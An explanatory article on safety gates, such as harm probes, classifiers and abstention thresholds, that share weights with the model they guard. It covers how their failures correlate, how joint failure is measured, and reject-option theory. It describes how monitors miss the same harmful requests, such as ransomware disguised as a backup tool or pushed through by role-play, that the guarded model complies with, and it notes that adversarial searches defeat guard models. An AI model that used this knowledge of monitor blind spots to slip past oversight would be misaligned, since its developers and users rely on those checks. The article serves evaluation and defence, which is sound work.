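# When a safety gate shares weights with the model it guards: do both fail on the same inputs?

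## What is a safety gate, and in what ways can it share weights with the policy?

A safety gate is a component of an AI system that can block, withhold or escalate what the system's main model produces. For example, a hospital's image classifier may pass a scan to a radiologist when its confidence is low, and a chatbot's operator may run a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons. The main model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that turns inputs into outputs or actions, such as an image classifier, a language model or a robot controller. Developers often build gates from the policy's own weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes, because this takes little extra compute and the gates are accurate. However, a gate built this way may fail on the same inputs as the policy, which are the inputs it is meant to catch.

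### A language assistant with a harm classifier

Suppose a user asks a language assistant for programmers to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion. The assistant splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A last set of weights turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and the assistant uses these scores to choose its reply one token at a time.

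Now the company adds a harm classifier. The cheapest kind takes an activation vector h from some layer and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply. This is a linear probe. A probe in general is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a model's internal activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe such a set-up at Google DeepMind for the model Gemini 2.5 Flash: they collect activations from a layer in the middle of the model, train probes on prompts with known labels, and trigger a countermeasure when the score passes the threshold.

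The backbone is the set of layers used to compute both the reply and the harm score. A head is the small set of layers that turns backbone activations into one output. The probe is a head, and so is the last step of the assistant, because a language model's final readout is a linear map from a hidden vector to scores (Lee and Kondor, 2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*). A probe on the last layer would therefore compute its harm score from the same vector the assistant uses for its reply, but with different weights.

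### Correctness gates and harm gates

A harm gate predicts whether a request or an output is harmful, whatever the policy does with it. A correctness gate predicts whether the policy's own answer is wrong, and withholds the answer if so. If a user asks when a programming language first appeared and the assistant gives the wrong year, the correctness gate should withhold the answer, but the harm gate should not. The harm gate should block working ransomware, which the correctness gate should let through because the code works.

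A correctness gate checks the policy's own answers, so the verdicts it should return change when the policy changes. Whether a request asks for ransomware is instead decided by a written rule, which stays the same whatever the policy is. Developers may write that rule to cover more than the harmful requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and accepts that its classifiers will block some benign requests as a "safety margin". Reverse engineering of malware is on the benign list. Exploit development counts as high-risk, and the classifiers are meant to block it even though security professionals do it every day.

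Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has examples of both kinds of gating. The two products are the same model, with the same weights. Fable 5.1, the version on general release, has stricter harm gates, and on most interfaces a request that trips them goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On factual questions, the model itself either answers or abstains. Mythos 5.1 abstained on these less often than its predecessor and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

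### Degrees of sharing

The policy and the gate can share activations on the same input, weights, the checkpoint (a saved state of a network in training) they both started from, and training data.

| Gate | Activations on this input | Weights | Starting checkpoint | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence | All | All | Same | Same |
| Head or probe on the policy's activations | All, up to the layer it reads | All, up to that layer | Same | Same for the backbone, new labels for the head |
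| Branch with retrained final layers | All, up to the branch | Same up to the branch, copies retrained after it | Same | Same, plus the gate's labels |
| Same model with a checking prompt | Some or none | All | Same | Same |
| Separate fine-tune of the same base model | None | Similar values, no longer identical | Same | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning |
| Another size from the same family | None | None | Different | Mostly the same |
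| Another developer's model | None | None | Different | Overlapping |

When the policy's own confidence serves as the gate, the same head produces both the answer and the confidence in it. The only addition is a threshold. For example, the assistant answers if the probability of its preferred answer exceeds 0.8 and abstains otherwise.

A probe adds a few weights of its own to those it shares with the policy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly elaborate example built at the company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and reads the activations of Beam-501B, a model more than a million times its size, at every token. A small recurrent network carries information forward, so each score reflects the conversation so far as well as the current token. The probe takes its features from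 Beam but learned what counts as harmful from a separate language model, which labelled the stretches of conversation used for training by working through a fixed series of policy questions.

A gate can also branch off from the policy, with final layers of its own to train. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the final layers of a large Claude model to complete a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". The policy keeps its original final layers, and both use the same earlier layers. They tried retraining 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear trend in performance as the number rose, which suggests that most of the information the gate uses was already present in the shared layers.

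Developers can also call the policy a second time and ask it to check the text. How many activations this gate shares with the policy depends on where the checking instructions go, because a standard language model computes each token's activations from only that token and the ones before it. If the instructions come after the user's text, the activations on that text are unchanged, and the gate shares them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a gate of this kind. If the instructions come first, every later activation can change. Kramár and colleagues used this order when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify prompts addressed to the same model. An instructions-first gate shares more weights with the policy than a retrained branch does but fewer activations, so the rows of the table can't be ranked by a single measure of sharing.

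An external monitor is a gate that runs as a separate model with its own weights. It can be a separate fine-tune, a model of another size or another developer's model. The one most closely related to the policy is a second fine-tune of the policy's base model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned a harm classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 and used its scores as training labels for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 itself. A model related to the policy can thus influence a gate through its training labels, and counting shared weights would not reveal that influence. It may not have mattered much here, since labels from their synthetic data pipeline led to similar performance.

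More often, the external monitor is a smaller sibling. The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Kramár and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro as gates for Flash. Siblings share no weights, but they can share nearly everything else. For example, the smaller Claude models that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared with their branches were trained on the same data mix as the large model.

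The gate most separate from the policy is a model from another developer. Alfano and colleagues used one as a baseline, with Kimi K3 reading the text that goes into and out of Beam. Even these two models may still have something in common, because developers train on much of the same public text. Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors from the activations of Qwen-7B to those of Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, without any labels for the second model. Some of what a probe can read is therefore common to models trained by separate teams. The transfer result does not show whether those models also make the same mistakes.

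Deployed systems mix these arrangements. In Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. The system then combines the probe's verdict with a separate language model's to determine whether to block. The Sonnet 4.5 system works similarly. In a trial from December 2025 to January 2026, its probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic. The final score gave the probe a weight of 0.55 and the external classifier 0.45. Neither system is simply a "separate model" gate, because traffic that the probe passes never reaches the external classifier. For those requests, the only gate is a probe on the policy. Google DeepMind has also put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

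### Why developers share

The most obvious reason to share weights is to save compute. The separate classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor about as capable as the policy could double it. Probes add very little because they use activations the policy has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the two approaches for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. A probe on all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many. Their full system still includes an external classifier, but it handles only escalated traffic, and Anthropic puts the whole system's added compute at about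 1%.

Sharing weights can also make a gate faster, at least when it checks the reply. An external monitor must process each new piece of text after the policy has written it, whereas a probe can score a token during the same pass that produces it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that runs probes inside the generation loop, where they can abort a request before the next token appears. Alfano and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.6% in output throughput with 64 simultaneous users, though they ran the probe on an extra graphics processor. The advantage mostly disappears for gates that check only the prompt, because a small separate classifier can run in parallel with the policy without delaying the first word of the reply. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that their retrained-layer gate may add delay there, because it needs extra computation on the policy.

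The last reason to share weights, and the one that makes sharing hard to give up, is the quality of the policy's features. A large policy has learned far more about language, code and chemistry than a small monitor can hold. In experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, one retrained layer on the large model detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the policy. The retrained layer did worse than the classifier on validation data similar to its training set but matched it on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers think this is because the larger backbone generalises better. They had not yet tested any of these gates against attackers who targeted them directly, and they warn that probes could do worse against such attacks, partly because a probe is part of the model under attack.

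### Ten layers of protection, or one

Safety engineers rarely rely on a single barrier. They use several, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once, a practice called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how correlated failures can undermine this practice, using the example of ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that the protections always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten protections add nothing.

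The assistant and its gate are two layers of defense, and together they can let through more or fewer harmful requests than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the assistant complies with one harmful request in ten, and the gate misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, one harmful request in a hundred gets through. If the gate misses exactly the requests the assistant complies with, one in ten gets through, the same as with no gate. Dung and Mai's two scenarios leave out a third case, in which the gate misses only requests the assistant refuses, so no harmful request gets through.

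Dung and Mai's paper does not show where real gates fall between these cases. It is a conceptual analysis of which of seven failure modes would defeat each of seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback and debate between AI systems. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share failure modes. They cover only methods of training and design, exclude monitoring, and measure no gates, so only the arithmetic applies to gates.

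Which of the policy's errors a gate shares depends largely on where the gate branches off from the policy. If a user presents ransomware as a backup tool and the policy's middle layers represent it as one, the policy helps, and a probe on those layers has no sign of extortion to detect. If the middle layers do represent extortion, but a role-play instruction in the prompt pushes the later layers into complying, the probe can still catch the request because the error arose after the branch. An external monitor built from the same base model branches off earlier, during training. It may inherit the base model's errors about malware, but not those the policy acquired in its own later fine-tuning.

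## How is joint failure measured?

Joint failure happens when the guarded model fails and the gate lets the failure through. The two error rates alone don't determine how often this happens, so evaluators have to run the model and the gate on the same inputs and count the inputs on which both fail.

### The joint-failure identity

Let p be the probability that the policy fails on an input, q the probability that the gate would let the input through, and r the correlation between the two events. Then

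P(both) = pq + r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to pairs of safeguards around a language model, but it holds for any two events. To derive it, give each event a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of the two variables is P(both) − pq, and their standard deviations are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and solving for P(both) gives the identity. When r = 0, P(both) = pq, which is the multiplication used in Dung and Mai's example of ten independent protections.

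Suppose the programmers' assistant complies with 2% of harmful requests and its harm gate misses 5% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of harmful requests get through. If r is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.0305, or about 0.9 percentage points, so about 1.0% get through.

The conditional miss rate, the share of the policy's failures that the gate lets through, is P(both)/p. In this example it rises from 5% to about 51%, so the gate catches only about half of the requests for which it is needed. An evaluator who tests the gate alone would not see this, because its overall miss rate on harmful requests stays at 5%.

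Dividing the identity by p gives

conditional miss rate = q + r·√(q(1−q)(1−p)/p)

Because p is in the denominator, a given correlation raises the conditional miss rate more when the policy fails rarely. At 2% compliance, each 0.01 of correlation adds about 1.5 percentage points. If better training cuts compliance to 0.1%, each 0.01 adds about 6.9 points. The gate then misses 74% of the policy's failures at a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak.

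The correlation also can't reach 1 when the two failure rates differ. The policy and the gate can't fail together more often than the policy fails, so in the example P(both) is at most 2% and r is at most 0.62. For p ≤ q, the maximum is √(p(1−q)/(q(1−p))), a formula given in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of gates for AI agents' actions. At this maximum, the gate misses every policy failure, so a reader who takes 0.62 for a moderate correlation would be approving a gate that adds no protection. Yang therefore reports each correlation both as a raw value and as a fraction of its maximum.

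A gate can catch a much larger share of harmful inputs overall than of the ones the model fails on. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the open harm classifier Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of 105 harmful requests that a model had answered, a conditional miss rate of about 95%. Its average catch rate on 24 external benchmarks was 30%, but those benchmarks contain different requests, so the gap isn't due only to the model's failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed make a cleaner comparison, on identical inputs. A probe on the middle layer of Llama-2-7b-chat blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts, or 64%. However, the model failed on nearly the same prompts with the probe as without it (r = 0.965), because the probe mostly blocked prompts that would not have succeeded anyway.

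Some harm gates read the policy's reply as well as the request. When the policy refuses, such a gate has no harmful reply to catch, so q and r have no clear meaning on those requests. The conditional miss rate is still meaningful because it uses only the requests on which the policy fails.

### Why zero correlation is bad news for a correctness gate

A harm gate that fails independently of the policy is good if q is small. A correctness gate, however, has to predict the policy's errors. If its decisions are independent of those errors, it rejects correct and incorrect answers at the same rate.

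Suppose the assistant gets 10% of factual questions wrong and the gate withholds 15% of all answers. A gate that picks answers at random withholds 15% of the wrong ones, so users still receive wrong answers to 8.5% of their questions. A gate that withholds the same number of answers but catches two thirds of the errors reduces that to 3.3%. The conditional miss rates are 85% and 33%. In the identity, q is 0.85 for both gates, and r is 0 for the random gate and about −0.48 for the useful one. Designers hope for r = 0 in a harm gate, but a correctness gate with r = 0 is no better than withholding answers at random. The conditional miss rate has the same meaning for both kinds of gate.

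Researchers who work on abstention usually report selective risk, the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is 3.9% for the useful gate here. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) instead recommends "generalized risk", which is the same as the joint failure rate because it counts undetected failures as a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones. Writing about safety-critical systems in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues call it the residual hazard, meaning the danger that remains with a monitor in place. They call the danger the monitor removes the safety gain, and the performance lost by using it the availability cost.

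A conditional miss rate should always be reported with the share of good inputs that the gate blocks, because a gate that blocks everything has a conditional miss rate of zero. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a vision-based aircraft landing system whose vision model made errors on about 20% of images. A set of monitors together rejected about half of the error sources, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If that figure is the share of all images that the monitors rejected needlessly, they rejected about 40% of images in total. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 40% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance.

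### Measures that treat both sides alike

Much of the evidence on overlapping errors comes from studies that compare two models on the same task, without a policy or a gate. These studies use symmetric measures, which give the same value if the two models are swapped.

The most common is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare image classifiers with people. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. Independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would agree in this sense on a share c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂). Error consistency is the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

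κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between human raters. Yang's data provide an example. Two judges, both Claude models, each checked 560 proposed agent actions that they should have blocked. Each missed 59, and they missed 29 together:

| | Judge B misses | Judge B catches |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A misses | 29 | 30 |
| Judge A catches | 30 | 471 |

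The judges are both right or both wrong on 500 of the 560 actions, so c_obs is 0.893. Each has an accuracy of 0.895, which makes c_exp 0.811, and κ is 0.081/0.189, or about 0.43. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two accuracies are equal, κ can be read as a rate of copying. Here, the overlap is what we would see if judge B copied judge A's result on 43% of the actions and decided independently on the rest. The conditional miss rate is more informative about safety. Judge B misses 10.5% of all actions but 49% of those that judge A misses.

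Yang also converts such counts into a number of layers, ln P(both) / ln g, where P(both) is the probability that both judges miss the same input and g is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. Two independent judges would count as two layers, but these two count as 1.3.

The odds ratio also summarises this table. It is the product of the "both" and "neither" cells divided by the product of the other two. Here that is 29 × 471 / (30 × 30), or about 15, compared with 1 if the failures were independent.

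To see what these measures hide, apply them to the harm gate from before. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the policy complies with 200 and the gate misses 500. Only the number of joint failures varies:

| Joint failures | Conditional miss rate | Correlation r | Error consistency κ | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 10 (independence) | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 102 | 51% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 25 |
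| 200 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.56 | infinite |

A perfect gate and an independent one differ by only 0.03 in r and κ. When every policy failure gets through the gate, κ is still only 0.56. Klein and colleagues point out that if exactly one of two models never errs, κ is zero however often the other does, and if neither errs, κ is undefined. Low error consistency between a strong model and a weak one may therefore reflect only their different accuracies.

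The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but it doesn't show how often failures occur. In the table, an odds ratio of 25 corresponds to a conditional miss rate of 51%. If the gate missed only 0.1% of the requests that the policy refuses, the same odds ratio would correspond to a conditional miss rate of about 2.4%.

### Measures that use the answers or the scores

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure for multiple-choice questions that uses both. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, and they use it to argue that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. It has the same form as error consistency,

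CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

but with new definitions of the two terms:

c_obs = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(oᵢ)·p₂(oᵢ)

c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1−m₁)(1−m₂) · average of 1/(k−1)

Here p₁(oᵢ) and p₂(oᵢ) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i, m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The first term is how often the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The second is how often two independent models with the same m₁ and m₂ would agree if they spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

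Goel and colleagues work through a case with two questions, each with options A and B. Model 1 gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first question and 0.8 and 0.2 on the second. Model 2 gives 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second. Both models get the first question right and the second wrong, so their error consistency is 1. Their c_obs is 0.61, m₁ and m₂ are both 0.55, and c_exp is 0.505, so their CAPA is 0.21.

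The low value partly reflects the models' uncertainty. If we compare model 1 with itself, c_obs is 0.75 and CAPA is only 0.49, even though a model shares all its own errors. CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers, and it requires both models to answer the question, so we can't use it with a probe that outputs a single harm score.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. On one dataset, where questions have three wrong options, random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time, but they found average agreement of about 60%. On their other main dataset, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce 12.7%. These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally plausible, which is rarely true.

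Their measure is closely related to the conditional miss rate of one type of correctness gate, a second model that answers the question itself and blocks the policy's answer if the two differ. This gate catches an error even when its own answer is wrong, as long as the two wrong answers are different. Suppose the second model also errs on half of the questions that the policy gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong option on 60% of those. The conditional miss rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Agreement when both are wrong is only the 60%, and doesn't measure how often both are wrong.

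For gates that output scores, some researchers use rank correlation, sorting the inputs by each gate's score and correlating the positions. Cunningham and colleagues did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to break the system's defences. The ranks from the probe and the small external classifier were less correlated than those from two external classifiers. The researchers suggest that this explains why the probe and the classifier work well together. Rank correlation is only indirect evidence of shared errors, because it covers all inputs, and most are not errors. Suppose half of the exchanges are harmful and two gates both score every harmful exchange above every harmless one, but order the exchanges within each half at random. Their rank correlation is 0.75, even though neither gate makes any errors. The comparison also involves only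 gates, so it doesn't measure whether either gate fails on the same inputs as the policy.

### What counts as a failure

All of these measures require someone to decide, for each input, whether the policy failed and whether the gate missed it. In Yang's study, gates could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions it should have blocked if a review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss, on the grounds that no human may be there to respond. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions.

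Deciding whether a policy complied is also difficult. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) counted a request as answered if the reply contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases. The paper also examined the openings of twelve replies to requests that a monitor had flagged and this method had counted as answered. Two refused in other words, about half were hedged or sanitised, and only three or four complied outright, so most of the monitor's apparent catches in that sample were not clear policy failures.

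Labelling errors matter most when failures are rare. If a policy fails on 0.1% of inputs and the labeller wrongly marks another 0.1% as failures, half of the replies labelled as failures are actually fine. A gate that checks the replies and correctly lets these through will appear to have missed failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their automated grader, a language model, gave different verdicts in 4.7% of pairs of identical calls.

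Even a correct measurement of overlap doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a quarter of inputs are hard, and two models with nothing in common each get a random 40% of the hard inputs wrong and all the others right. Each model is wrong on 10% of inputs. They are wrong together on 4%, four times as often as independence predicts, and r is 0.33. Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' excess overlap came from such shared difficulty and got estimates from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and defined a miss. To attribute overlap to shared weights, researchers need to test a comparison gate that doesn't share the model's weights on the same inputs. Otherwise, a conditional miss rate of 51% shows that the gate is poor protection for this policy, but not that a separate model would do better.

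### How many policy failures it takes

The conditional miss rate can be estimated only from policy failures, which are scarce in ordinary test sets. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), at least 93% of seven models' responses to malicious prompts were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts led any of the models to respond harmfully.

If a gate catches all 300 policy failures that an evaluator collects, its true conditional miss rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Drug safety researchers call this calculation the "rule of three." *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if a side effect appears in none of n patients, the upper limit on its risk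 is 3/n.

Collecting 300 failures takes about 15,000 harmful requests if the policy fails on 2% of them, and 300,000 if it fails on 0.1%. Someone has to label the policy's output on each request. The failures must also be independent. Ten requests reworded thirty times each give much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated requests.

Symmetric measures are also imprecise when samples are small. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 inputs, a 95% confidence interval for error consistency is still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the differences between people and machines that such studies are meant to detect. In Yang's study, a layer of handwritten rules and one of the judges jointly missed only two of 560 actions, and the 90% interval for their odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the two could rarely fail together or be strongly coupled.

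Evaluators can get more failures by testing a weaker policy or by searching for inputs that defeat the current one. Alotaibi and Ahmed did both, choosing a weakly trained model as their main target because a correlation is undefined when either the policy or the gate never fails. On a model that refused more, three estimates of the same correlation were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. But failures found by a search may not resemble those that occur in use, or those another search would find. With the same guard model in place, 3% of attempts succeeded under one search method and 19% under another, although the second tried only a thirtieth as many candidates.

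## What does reject-option theory say about a gate built from the classifier itself?

Reject-option theory covers classifiers that may decline to answer. In its oldest form, the gate is a threshold on the policy's own confidence, so the policy and gate share all their weights. This arrangement is ideal if the policy's probabilities are correct, and the theory also shows what goes wrong when they aren't. The theory applies only to correctness gates.

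### Chow's rule

Suppose a hospital's image classifier reads a scan x, and let p(y|x) be the true probability that the correct label is y. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and passing the scan to a radiologist has a loss of c. With c = 0.1, the hospital would accept up to ten referrals to avoid one wrong answer.

If the classifier answers y, the expected cost is 1 − p(y|x). Its cheapest answer is therefore the most probable label, at a cost of 1 − p_max(x), where p_max(x) is the largest of the probabilities. A referral is cheaper when 1 − p_max(x) > c, which gives the rule

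reject if p_max(x) < 1 − c

Chow's rule takes the option with the lowest expected loss on each scan. This also gives the lowest average loss, because the hospital can decide each scan separately. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rates alone. If the operator lowers the threshold slightly from 1 − t, the newly answered scans have an error probability of t, so the error rate rises by t times the fall in the reject rate. Adding up these increases gives the error rate without any labelled scans.

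The best answer is the label with the largest true probability, and the best gate is a threshold on that same probability. So when the true probabilities are known, sharing doesn't make the gate any worse. The system still makes mistakes. If a label has a probability of 0.95 given a medical scan, it will be wrong 5% of the time, and nothing in the scan can predict when. A separate gate would need other information, such as the patient's history, to do better.

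### When the probabilities are estimates

Real classifiers have only estimates of these probabilities. Suppose the hospital's scans fall into three groups:

| Scans | Share | True probability of the chosen label | Classifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blurred | 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| From an unfamiliar scanner | 10% | 0.60 | 0.97 |

At c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. With the true probabilities, Chow's rule refers the unfamiliar scans and answers the rest, and 1.7% of all scans get a wrong answer. With the estimates, it answers every scan, and 5.7% get a wrong answer. The conditional miss rate rises from 30% to 100%. The classifier is wrong on 40% of the unfamiliar scans, so answering one has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for referring it. Chow's method of calculating the error rate also fails, because with the estimates it gives only 2% instead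 of the actual 5.7%.

In this example the estimation error misleads only the gate, because the chosen label is still the most probable one. The error would mislead both if the label estimated at 0.97 had a true probability of 0.4 and another label had 0.6. The classifier would then pick the less probable label and the gate would accept it, both because of the same wrong estimate. A gate with its own estimate might catch this, if that estimate isn't wrong in the same way.

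*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an improvement on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. If the unfamiliar scans all received the label "benign", the hospital could raise the threshold for that label to 0.98. This would also send the blurred benign scans to the radiologist, and would work only while the errors stayed within one class.

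### Risk and coverage

Chow's rule requires a price for each rejection, which many operators can't name. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, instead describe a gate by two quantities. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it rejects, and let ℓ be the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Coverage Φ and selective risk R are

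Φ = E[g(X)]

R = E[ℓ·g(X)] / Φ

The joint failure rate is their product, R·Φ. Varying the threshold produces a curve of risk against coverage. For the hospital, some points on it are:

| Coverage | Selective risk, scans ordered by true probability | Selective risk, scans ordered by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

If the gate uses the estimates and refers a fifth of the scans to a radiologist, the classifier is slightly less accurate on the remaining scans than on the full set, because the gate refers the blurred scans and keeps the unfamiliar ones.

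An operator can set a target instead of a penalty for rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses maximising coverage while keeping the selective risk below a limit. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) also describes the reverse, minimising risk at a fixed coverage. If the probabilities are known, the best gate for either target is still a threshold on p_max. If the system answered one scan and rejected another with a lower error probability, swapping the two would reduce the risk at the same coverage.

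El-Yaniv and Wiener's own results are about learning from limited data, where the best gate is quite different. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that some classifier in the family under study is always right. Many classifiers in the family may fit the training data, and the gate accepts an input only when all of those classifiers agree on its label. The perfect classifier is one of them, so the agreed label must be correct. No other gate that guarantees zero errors has higher coverage.

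If the family of classifiers is finite, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of inputs the gate rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With linear classifiers, the gate must reject everything on some distributions, but it can accept a large share of inputs when the data come from a mixture of Gaussians. The linear version is easy to run. To test an input, the system adds it to the training data with one label and then with the other, and rejects it if a linear boundary can separate the data in both cases.

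This gate depends on classifiers other than the policy that fit the same data but may disagree on new inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the usual heuristic, thresholding a classifier's confidence, doesn't produce this gate. Its guarantee also requires the family to contain a perfect classifier. Otherwise, all the classifiers that fit the data may agree on a wrong answer.

### Learning the rejector as a separate function

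Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, train two functions, a predictor h and a rejector r, and allow each to come from a different family of functions. A confidence threshold is the special case in which r depends only on the predictor's scores. The system rejects when r(x) ≤ 0, and its loss on an input with the correct label y is

L = 1[h(x) ≠ y]·1[r(x) > 0] + c·1[r(x) ≤ 0]

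where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is 1 exactly when the predictor fails and the gate lets the failure through, so its average is the joint failure rate.

Minimising this loss directly is intractable for most families of functions, so researchers train on smoother substitutes. In *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) prove for several substitutes that bringing the substitute loss close to its minimum also limits how far the real loss can be above its own minimum. They cover problems with more than two classes, as well as a two-stage setting in which developers train and freeze the predictor before training the rejector. The two-stage setting matches how a gate is usually added to an existing policy.

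A separate rejector can beat a confidence threshold when the predictor's confidence doesn't depend on the features that determine where it fails. Mao and colleagues use an example with linear functions to argue against classifiers that treat rejection as one more class. A simplified version of the example also works against confidence thresholds.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a disc with coordinates x₁ and x₂. In the right half, the label is 1 above the horizontal axis and 2 below it. In the left half, each label is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Given enough of this data, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, would learn to predict the label from the sign of x₂, with confidence that grows with distance from the horizontal axis. It would be wrong on 25% of inputs.

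A threshold on this confidence rejects a horizontal strip around the axis. The strip covers equal parts of the left and right halves, so the selective risk is 25% at every coverage. The rejector r(x) = x₁ is also linear, but it rejects the left half and leaves no errors. At c = 0.1, the best confidence threshold rejects everything and has an average loss of 0.1, while the separate rejector has an average loss of 0.05.

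The rejector has the same two coordinates as the predictor, but it does better because it uses x₁, which the predictor's confidence doesn't depend on. A head on a shared backbone can do the same only if the backbone still represents x₁. If the earlier layers passed on only x₂, which is all the classifier needs to choose a label, every head would have a selective risk of 25%. The rejector would then need to branch off earlier or have its own backbone.

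Some experiments support separate rejectors. Cortes and colleagues report that their algorithms notably improved on the best existing confidence-based algorithm. Mao and colleagues found that their two-stage method consistently outperformed the best existing methods that treat rejection as a class on three image datasets, but this doesn't show how it compares with a confidence threshold. SelectiveNet and other neural networks with trained rejection heads build on the same idea.

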